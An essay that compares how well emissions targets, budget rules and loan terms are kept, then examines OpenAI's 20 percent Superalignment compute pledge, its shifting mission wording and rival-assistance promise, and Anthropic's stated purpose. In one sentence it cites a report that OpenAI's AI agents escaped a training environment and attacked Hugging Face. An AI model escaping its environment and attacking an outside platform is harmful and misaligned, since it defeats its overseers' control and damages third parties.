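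The three companies in the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three had admitted the failure themselves. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8 percent and FedEx's fell 4.2 percent, after adjusting for normal returns. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are far too few to estimate a penalty, but they suggest that companies can be penalized when people hear about a failure, and that the penalty falls on those honest enough to report it.

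Targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, where 34 percent of companies had a target disappear, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. The cost and detection model gives the same result when monitoring improves but revising a pledge still carries little penalty. Jiang and colleagues also offer another possible explanation, that companies in countries without such laws may report their achievements less reliably.

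The size of the promised cut did not predict failure. But a percentage is a poor measure of stringency, since a 24 percent cut may be easy for a software company and very hard for a steelmaker. The result therefore may not contradict the argument of Downs and colleagues that demanding commitments are the ones that break. The results by industry fit their argument better. In the energy sector, only two companies reported a failure, but about 39 percent had targets that disappeared. Health care and finance had some of the highest rates of achievement.

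The study gives each prediction some support. Companies reported meeting most of their exact targets, but a large minority of targets eroded with little outside attention. The study includes no vague targets, so it can't be used to tell whether companies that promised only to "reduce our footprint" did better or worse.

### Budget rules

Budget rules are a useful contrast with emissions targets because governments publish the debt and deficit figures that the rules limit. By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one budget rule that set a lasting numerical limit on government debt, deficits or spending. Average compliance was about 60 percent, according to *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff note by Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025).

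The strictest measure of compliance compares the actual deficit or debt with the limit, even if the government had formally suspended the rule. Another counts a suspension as compliance, and a third relies on the judgment of national authorities or IMF country teams. The choice of measure matters most for the pandemic, when many governments used escape clauses that let them exceed their limits legally.

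Compliance with fiscal rules was already poor before the pandemic. Between 2014 and 2019, according to the IMF (2025), about 60 percent of advanced economies broke their debt rules, but only 20 percent broke their deficit rules. In emerging and developing economies, 40 percent broke each kind of rule. Both rules contain a number that outsiders can compare with published figures, so neither specificity nor verifiability easily explains the gap in advanced economies. A likelier reason is that a government sets its deficit every year but inherits most of its debt.

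More than two-thirds of the countries have also rewritten their rules since the pandemic. Armenia and Costa Rica excluded some public bodies or types of spending, and members of the Eastern Caribbean Currency Union gave themselves longer to reach their goals. Chile and Colombia instead tightened their rules by adding a debt rule.

Governments often disregarded early rules because they were too rigid, so later versions sensibly made room for severe shocks. Acalin and colleagues find that this flexibility helped governments respond to the pandemic but did not lead to stronger compliance. Many escape clauses specify what triggers a suspension but not when it ends, and governments often extended suspensions for three or four years, even after the shock had passed.

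On this record, a visible breach does not seem to be enough to make a government keep its word. Acalin and colleagues attribute part of the problem to weak consequences, since low interest rates before the pandemic left governments with large deficits under little market pressure. Investors do seem to value rules that specify in advance what must happen after a breach. Governments with strong correction mechanisms of this kind pay 0.3 to 0.75 percentage points less in sovereign spreads, the extra interest lenders charge for a country's risk.

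A fiscal rule can restrain a government even when the government breaks it. A government that promises to keep its deficit below 3 percent of national income and then runs 3.5 percent has broken its rule, but it might have run 5 percent without one. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* that governments with stronger rules tend to be more fiscally disciplined, although disciplined governments may also be more willing to adopt strong rules. Compliance rates can't show whether the rules caused the discipline, and they don't cover governments that promised only to be prudent.

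### Loan contracts

A bank has more power over a borrower than the public has over a finance ministry. A loan agreement fixes the amount, interest rate and repayment date, and usually includes covenants, which are conditions such as a cap on the borrower's total debt. The bank can check these conditions against the borrower's accounts and act if the borrower breaks them.

Even so, the exact terms rarely last. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, found that publicly traded American companies and financial institutions renegotiated more than 90 percent of their long-term credit agreements before they were due to end, usually fairly early, and made large changes to the amount, repayment date and price. Roberts (2015), in *The role of dynamic renegotiation and asymmetric information in financial contracting*, found that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five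 times, or once every nine months.

Loan contracts are the least durable promises considered here if durability means that the text stays unchanged. But Roberts and Sufi found that distress or default was rarely the reason for a change. The main reason was new information about the borrower's credit and investment opportunities or about the wider economy, so frequent revision doesn't mean that most borrowers are in trouble. Their study measures revision rather than fulfilment, and it has no vague contracts for comparison. A contract that required a company only to "borrow prudently" would seldom need an amendment but would give the lender very little protection.

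### What carries over to AI labs

The emissions study is probably the most applicable to AI labs, because they also write their own pledges and report on themselves. A search for announced failures would have found fewer than a quarter of the companies that didn't report meeting their emissions targets. This suggests that anyone tracking a lab's pledges should keep a dated list and ask about each one when it is due.

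The OGP result applies less easily to AI labs. Specific commitments did better in a system where a researcher in each country interviewed officials and graded every commitment. If researchers don't have that kind of access to a lab, exact wording may do little to make the lab keep a promise about how it uses its chips.

Emissions targets and budget rules both have completion rates of about 60 percent, but the emissions figure rests on companies' own reports and the budget figure largely on published accounts. Neither rate is a sensible starting estimate for AI labs, whose pledges are far fewer and cover very different things.

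Elections hold governments accountable in a way that labs mostly escape. Voters judge a government on a scheduled date, and opposition parties have a strong incentive to remind them of its broken promises. A lab's customers can leave at any time, but they have no common date for reviewing its record.

Lenders have audited accounts and a contract that the borrower can't change alone. A borrower who wants looser terms has to ask, and the lender can refuse or demand a higher interest rate. A lab that wants to loosen a voluntary pledge usually needs no outsider's agreement. Frequent revision is therefore more worrying in a lab's safety policy than in a loan, where the other side has accepted each change. If companies and banks need to adjust exact terms every nine months, a lab that pledges a fixed amount of computing capacity for several years will probably want to change it long before the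 period ends.

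## What did OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge promise, and was it kept?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to dedicate 20 percent of its compute to the problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. Less than eleven months later, both had resigned and OpenAI had closed the team. People familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI told US senators that it was still upholding the pledge.

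These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because OpenAI fixed very little in the pledge apart from the number.

### The wording

OpenAI promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI called a new team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem but expected "many teams to contribute", some by developing methods and others by scaling them up.

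The plan needed a lot of compute because the team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align superintelligence. Leike told Daniel Filan (2023) in episode 24 of the AI safety podcast AXRP that the strategy was to turn compute into alignment, and that the pledge showed the company's support for it.

Filan asked why the figure was 20 percent and not 5 or 80. Leike answered that it had to be large enough to show OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger share would have made people doubt the company could deliver it and still train leading models. He also said nobody knew how much compute the work would need. So the number was mainly a signal, and it lacked the kind of principle that Schelling thought makes a figure easier to defend.

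OpenAI's pledge stated an amount, a base and a deadline, which is more than most safety pledges contain, but it didn't specify a unit. Companies measure compute in chips, hours of chip time, electrical power or money, and a fifth by one measure isn't necessarily a fifth by another. If OpenAI set aside the oldest fifth of its chips, for example, they would do much less than a fifth of the computation.

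The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so nobody could say how much compute was due by any date before the end of the fourth year, and it didn't specify who would report on progress. Leike told Filan that if the team failed to solve the problem in four years, it would have to tell the public. He also argued that people independent of a lab should do any audit of its alignment work, but OpenAI didn't attach a duty to disclose failure or an independent audit to the compute pledge.

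The pledge's base is less exact than it looks. Leike told Filan that "secured" covered all the compute OpenAI could use at the time, plus everything it had ordered but not yet received. He gave the same definition to Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. OpenAI's announcement didn't include this definition or give a figure for either part.

The phrase "over the next four years" is grammatically ambiguous. It could describe when OpenAI would hand over the compute, which is how most people read it, or the compute itself, meaning everything that OpenAI's existing contracts would supply until mid-2027. A company with large orders outstanding would have to provide far more compute under the second reading.

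The pledge was also unclear about who would receive the compute. OpenAI's opening summary mentioned the new team and the 20 percent in the same sentence and said the compute was for "this effort". Further down, OpenAI promised the compute for solving the problem. Many readers concluded that the team would get it, but Leike told Wiblin within weeks that it was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, he said, the team might develop a method and pass it to another team that was better at scaling, which would then use much of the compute.

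Finally, it's not clear what "dedicating" compute requires. Leike told Filan that the researchers might need much less than 20 percent, or might need more and have to ask for it. That sounds like an allowance that researchers can draw on, whereas most coverage treated the pledge as a quota that OpenAI had to fill. If the pledge was an allowance, OpenAI could use less than 20 percent without breaking it, as long as it didn't turn down requests within that amount.

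### How much is a fifth?

The missing schedule alone leaves the total size of the pledge uncertain by a factor of four. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

The sentence that OpenAI published fits three different ways of allocating the compute. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 chips in July 2023. If it gave alignment researchers 20 percent each year, they would have 200 chips for all four years. If it gave them 5 percent each year, they would have 50 chips, which do as much work in four years as 200 chips do in one. If it left most of that smaller total until the end, they would have 10 or 20 chips for three years and between 140 and 170 in the fourth.

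Many people understood the pledge as a larger one, a fifth of all OpenAI's compute as the company grew. Wiblin introduced his interview with Leike by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its compute, without mentioning that the percentage was of a fixed amount. When Filan asked Leike whether the share would stay the same as OpenAI acquired more compute, Leike replied that it would depend on how things went. Wiblin put a similar question to him from a sceptical listener, and Leike said the right comparison was with other investments in alignment, not with OpenAI's spending on making its models more capable.

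OpenAI has since published figures that show how much the base matters. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A gigawatt, a billion watts of electrical power, is a common measure of data centre size.

Friar gave no separate figure for July 2023, so the table uses 0.2 gigawatts as the base and treats each year's figure as the capacity available all year. Each percentage is a share of OpenAI's total capacity in the given year.

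| What OpenAI would owe | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, divided over four years | 0.01 GW (5%) | 0.01 GW (1.7%) | 0.01 GW (0.5%) |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, every year | 0.04 GW (20%) | 0.04 GW (6.7%) | 0.04 GW (2.1%) |
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 0.04 GW (20%) | 0.12 GW (20%) | 0.38 GW (20%) |

By 2025 the largest of these amounts is 38 times the smallest. The gap in computing work is probably wider than this gap in power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A reader who remembered "20 percent of OpenAI's compute" and a lawyer who read the sentence closely could expect very different things from the same pledge.

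Counting purchase orders could considerably raise the figures in the first two rows. Friar wrote that companies must commit to compute years in advance, so OpenAI may have ordered much more by July 2023 than it was running. If its orders had tripled the base to 0.6 gigawatts, a fifth would be 0.12 gigawatts. If OpenAI had provided that amount every year, it would still have been about 6 percent of the company's compute in 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether the orders were that large.

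Friar's figures also allow a rough estimate of how demanding the pledge was. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. Friar argued that revenue tracked compute and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. At that ratio, 0.04 gigawatts corresponds to about $400 million of revenue a year. The estimate is crude because OpenAI also uses its compute for training and research, and moving a few chips from alignment to ChatGPT wouldn't necessarily have raised revenue. Still, it suggests that the pledge was a serious sacrifice in 2023 if OpenAI had to provide a fifth of its compute stock every year. By 2025, the same amount of compute would have corresponded to about 2 percent of revenue.

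### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI made no special allocation. The team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter.

Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

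The quarterly budget may explain much of the outcome. Over four years, the alignment researchers would have had to compete with product teams for the same chips sixteen times. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies each time, since the pledge had already attracted publicity and recruits. OpenAI had no separate reserve of compute that would have taken the decision out of the budget process.

The team seems to have depended on Sutskever to protect its compute. In November 2023, he voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days, after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever never came back to work. According to Kahn's sources, nobody else on the team had the standing to argue successfully for its compute. Five of them said the shortage got worse after that, but another said the team had been short from the beginning.

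Leike supported part of this account on the record. After he resigned in May 2024, he wrote in a series of posts that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no percentage. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the team had more ambitious ideas but lacked the compute to pursue them. Sutskever testified in court in May 2026 that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

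Kahn's sources had reasons to be bitter, but their account is specific about who refused the requests and how the budget worked, and it agrees with what Leike wrote publicly. It is good evidence that the team got far less than a fifth and was turned down when it asked for more. It is weaker evidence about how much compute OpenAI as a whole used for superintelligence alignment, because people on one team may not know what others were using.

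According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Tech Brew didn't specify what the percentage was a share of, and the size of the shortfall depends heavily on that.

If the team's 1 to 2 percent was a share of the July 2023 stock, the team got between a fifth and two-fifths of what it was due, even under the smallest version of the pledge, 5 percent a year. If it was instead a share of the 0.6 gigawatts OpenAI was running in 2024, the team got 0.006 to 0.012 gigawatts, or 3 to 6 percent of the 2023 stock. That is roughly what the smallest version required, at least in electrical power. The share would have been worth less if the chips were old or if the pledge's base was larger because it included purchase orders.

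A figure that seems to prove OpenAI broke its promise doesn't quite prove it without the denominator. The same is true of Kahn's finding that the team never came near 20 percent, because if the pledge meant 5 percent a year, the team wasn't supposed to get there in its first ten months. This doesn't make the smallest version of the pledge the right one.

### OpenAI's defence

On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

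Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. According to NDTV (2024), he said the company would continue to uphold the promise. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years, and that it had always meant this to cover safety work across the company, not just in one team. He didn't tell the senators how much compute OpenAI had allocated so far. Altman posted a similar statement the next day.

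The terms changed a little each time somebody restated them.

| Who and when | A fifth of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | Superintelligence alignment | The next four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Compute it had secured | AI safety across the company | Several years |
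| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Kwon was right that OpenAI had never promised the compute to one team. The announcement supports him, as does the explanation Leike gave Wiblin almost a year before the dispute began. Critics who say that OpenAI promised the Superalignment team a fifth of its compute are relying on the announcement's opening summary and overlooking the more detailed sentence below it.

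But Kwon also replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", which the announcement doesn't support. In it, OpenAI said the new work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. The senators had made the substitution easier by asking about "AI safety", so Kwon could say yes without returning to the pledge's original wording.

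The pledge is also much easier to meet if the broader category counts. Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models had become a large project involving probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, and that much of the work went into making ChatGPT a good product. OpenAI would have done this work without the pledge. By 2025, a fifth of its 2023 compute stock was only about 2 percent of the compute it had, so if OpenAI counts this work, it might have met the pledge without changing any of its plans.

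OpenAI's priorities had moved in the same direction. Responding to Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised testing the models then under development. Kahn described this as a shift away from theoretical work on making future, more powerful models safe. There are reasonable arguments for that approach, but in 2023 OpenAI had promised compute for work on the safety of future models.

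A better defence is that low compute use in the first year could have been sensible, because the plan would need most of its compute later. In mid-2023, Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods were ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the researchers still had to learn how to use the compute wisely. He roughly expected them to understand the main techniques by mid-2025 and to mostly finish the automated researcher by mid-2026. Only then would they have needed to run it on a huge scale. However, this defence works only if the researchers didn't want more compute in the first year, and Kahn's sources said they asked for it repeatedly.

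### Was the pledge kept?

OpenAI most clearly broke the pledge if it is read as an allowance. Its leaders turned down compute requests from the team they had called their chief bet on the problem, even though that team had received far less than any reading of 20 percent a year would have given it. Leike had described the pledge as an assurance that compute would be available when researchers needed it, but by his account and Kahn's, it wasn't.

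If the pledge required a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute every year, OpenAI also very probably broke it in the first ten months. The main team got a small fraction of that amount, so to keep the pledge, other teams would have had to use nearly all the rest for superintelligence alignment. Kwon had every reason to mention such work to the senators if it existed, but he said only that the commitment covered safety in general.

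If the pledge meant 5 percent a year, the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI may have been well behind or close to schedule when it closed the team, depending on the denominator the New Yorker used and the size of OpenAI's purchase orders. If OpenAI was free to leave most of the compute until the final year, nobody can show a breach before July 2027. It could still easily provide 14 to 17 percent of the 2023 stock in that year, which would take about 0.03 gigawatts, less than 2 percent of what it was running in 2025. It is less clear whether OpenAI has enough people working on the problem to use that compute. According to Tech Brew, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety.

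OpenAI broke the pledge as Leike, who co-wrote the announcement, had explained it. It may well be keeping the much easier pledge that Kwon described to the senators. The announcement's literal wording falls somewhere between the two, but if OpenAI has to rely on the loosest reading, it has at least gone back on what it led people to expect.

A different 20 percent figure has since appeared in the news. In *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Constantin (2026) reported on the extra compute OpenAI needs to monitor its riskiest work. That figure is an overhead on that work, not a share of the company's capacity.

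### How the two predictions fare

People who expect specific pledges to erode first can point to the timing. OpenAI benefited immediately, using the announcement to advertise jobs, and Wiblin called the project the best-resourced effort of its kind as far as he knew. But chips stayed scarce, and according to the sources, the company was refusing requests for them within months.

But the pledge became easier to keep over time, contrary to what the erosion argument assumes. OpenAI had fixed the base in 2023, so the pledged compute was a smaller share of its total each year. The pledge was hardest to keep at the start, when it covered a fifth of all the compute the company had. This gave OpenAI a reason to delay, and because the pledge set no yearly schedule, the company could do so without openly breaking its word.

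Everyone who restated the pledge kept the 20 percent figure, and Kwon and Altman added "at least". But the descriptions of the base, the recipient and the period changed, and OpenAI had defined all three loosely or not at all. This is the kind of reinterpretation to expect from vague pledges if the case for early erosion is right. It was possible with a numerical pledge because the number was attached to vague terms.

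How the story came out gives some support to the durability argument. Kahn's sources only needed to know that the team's compute was nowhere near the promised fifth, not the exact amount, and readers immediately understood what that meant. If OpenAI had promised "substantial" compute, the same people could have complained that they had too little, but Kahn could hardly have reported that the company never delivered. The senators also had a definite figure to ask about.

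In the same announcement, OpenAI made a vaguer promise, saying it planned to share the results of the work "broadly". The team's December 2023 paper may have been enough to meet that, and it would be hard to argue that it wasn't. This doesn't make the vague promise more durable, because OpenAI could meet it almost by accident, whereas meeting the compute pledge would have meant giving up something it wanted.

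The pledge's exact wording couldn't make up for the lack of verification. No outsider could see how OpenAI divided its chips, so the public learned whether the pledge was being kept only when insiders talked. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised the company. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing that equity, their jobs or both. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company later promised not to enforce most non-disparagement agreements. For the first ten months of the pledge, though, the insiders who could check it had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

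OpenAI appears to have suffered little after the story came out. Its revenue roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, so customers did not leave in noticeable numbers. Losing staff may have hurt it more. Besides Sutskever and Leike, at least six safety researchers left in the months before Kahn's article, and one, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the company's leadership. They had other reasons to leave, including the fight over Altman's firing, and it's impossible to say how many would have stayed if the team had received the promised compute.

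The case therefore resembles the hidden specific pledge in the cost and detection model, which a company breaks quietly because few people can see it. It is not evidence of whether OpenAI would have kept a visible pledge. OpenAI could have made this one visible, for example by setting a number of chip-hours for each year, defining the research that counted, and appointing an outside auditor to publish the total. The first figure would then have been due in July 2024, the month the senators asked for one.

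## Have the labs' broad mission statements held?

OpenAI was turning down requests for compute within months of promising it, but it has said since 2015 that it works for the benefit of humanity. Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their purposes in similar terms. That idea has survived at all three labs, but the wording around it has changed, most of all at OpenAI, which has cut several phrases that might have constrained the lab.

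### OpenAI's mission

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

OpenAI has since edited the announcement. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the original, which expressed the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase a day later. OpenAI's website now has "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without "safely", under the original date and with no note of the change. OpenAI may only have wanted to fix an awkward sentence, but anyone who relies on its website for the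 2015 text will get the wrong wording.

Tax returns give a better record, because US nonprofits have to describe their mission every year and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for their exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | OpenAI's description of its mission |
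|---|---|
| 2016 | Benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2018 | Drops the promise to share openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity" |

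The last change attracted the most attention. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, pointed out in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that it coincided with OpenAI's shift to becoming a more profit-focused business. Altman signed OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)* in November 2025, a few weeks after the company restructured.

The word "safely" appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier filing as Fortune (2026) reported, although every earlier version mentioned safe AI in some form. OpenAI had also used almost the same wording as the new sentence since 2018 in its Charter, a statement of the principles behind its work, and the Charter's mission sentence never contained "safely". The deletion is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI changed its views on safety than the headlines suggested. However, the Charter immediately goes on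 to promise "safe and beneficial AGI", and the tax return no longer includes any similar wording.

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap. Yet for years the nonprofit continued to describe its mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", most recently in OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024). The phrase no longer matched how OpenAI operated, because the work was being done in a company that depended on investors, though a defender could say that it described only the nonprofit, which had no shareholders.

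OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI kept its mission statement, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control under an agreement with California. The restructuring removed the cap on returns, which OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had presented as a safeguard against the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit.

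Critics say little remains of the mission in practice. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. It lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years. It also cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

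Defenders can cite *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026), which reported that OpenAI gave up a stock market listing in 2026 over safety concerns. The Foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to its board. According to the scorecard, the appointment looked like public relations because it came during an uproar over safety and about six weeks before a deadline for adding a director.

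None of this settles whether OpenAI has broken its mission, because it's hard to say what would count as breaking it. Suppose AGI doubled the world's income but left a tenth of workers permanently worse off. OpenAI would have failed if "all of humanity" means every person, but it could claim success if the phrase means humanity overall. The mission also concerns a technology that OpenAI is still working towards, so the company can defend almost any present decision as a step towards fulfilling it. The clearest breach would be a deliberate attempt to reserve the benefits for a few people, such as selling one government exclusive control of the technology.

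### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

The Charter also contains a promise much more demanding than the mission. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

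This pledge specifies an action and something close to a number, but OpenAI decides whether the rival shares its values, whether the rival is ahead and how likely the rival is to succeed. The trigger is only an example of what "might" apply, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

Under the cost and detection model, keeping the promise costs OpenAI almost nothing until a rival qualifies, and then it could cost the company most of its business. A promise like that can stay on a website for years without anyone learning whether the company would keep it.

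An early test came in 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. According to a New Yorker account quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put preserving the promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though Altman says he doesn't remember this. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

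That may be an exaggeration. OpenAI could stop competing with a rival, or lend it researchers and chips, without merging. But Microsoft could now veto a merger, the fullest form of assistance, even though the Charter's wording had not changed.

Nothing since then has clearly triggered the promise. In June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid rise towards superintelligence, and The New Yorker suggested that this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to start cooperating. However, the promise applies only if a particular rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and Altman was writing about the technology in general. The case that the promise had been triggered became stronger when Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had moved ahead "on multiple fronts" and had overtaken OpenAI in value.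 Even so, a commercial lead doesn't show that Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI would surely dispute that it had fallen behind.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to assist a rival still stands. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) set out five principles and repeated the mission but left out the promise. He wrote only that OpenAI expected "periods" when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles*, Desmarais (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

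Altman didn't withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June. But OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work in its public policy agenda that month. Altman had promised to be open about "when, how, and why" the principles change, but he didn't mention the missing promise or explain why he had left it out. The closest parallel is with the companies that stopped mentioning their emissions targets.

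OpenAI has since cooperated with its rivals, though this falls far short of standing down for one of them. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

Competition law now gives OpenAI a stronger reason for caution than it had as a small nonprofit lab. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, described a suit in which four consumers accuse leading labs of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. If talk of slowing down can lead to a lawsuit, an agreement between the two largest rivals to stop competing probably would too.

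### Anthropic's legal purpose

Anthropic's mission has been in its certificate of incorporation since 2021. The mission was originally to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", according to documents that Willison (2026) compared. Later versions replace the second phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic had made the change by October 2023, when *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) quoted the new wording. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before offering shares to the public, keeps that purpose.

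The edit removed nothing that anyone could have checked. If anything, "long term" suits a company worried about catastrophes better than "cultural improvement" did.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this gives the board "legal latitude", for example when it decides whether to deploy a system. Directors may put safety ahead of profit, but they will rarely have to.

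Anthropic added a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect a majority of the board. The co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. By Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Whether Anthropic keeps to its mission therefore depends heavily on who holds these positions.

Only an extreme action would show that Anthropic had broken its stated purpose. Few people would call it responsible to release, without safeguards, a model that Anthropic's own tests had shown could help amateurs build a biological weapon. Most real decisions are less clear. One expert may consider a release reckless, and another may think it is the best way to find flaws while they are still minor.

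### What Anthropic said about the pace of AI

Much of the criticism of Anthropic is instead about whether it promised not to speed up AI development. The answer depends on whether one relies on what the company wrote or on what people remember hearing.

From the beginning, Anthropic wrote that it would build more powerful AI. Its first funding announcement, in May 2021, gave its goal as research that would allow "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" (quoted in Matuschak, *Anthropic AI*). In March 2023, however, Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally didn't publish its research on making models more capable, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

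As an example of this caution, Anthropic said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

The statement expresses a wish about publishing research. In the same document, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need to work on the most advanced models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. It also warned that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers far behind. The Harvard forum's account includes the stronger claim that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. These documents contain no promise to stay behind other labs.

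*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post acknowledges that this was "not a hard public commitment". In a discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the front, to avoid accelerating a race.

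These accounts are second-hand memories of conversations, and other people who dealt with the company in those years did not get that impression. Still, the accounts suggest that more than one person believed Anthropic would hold back, which may have helped it attract money and staff it would not otherwise have had.

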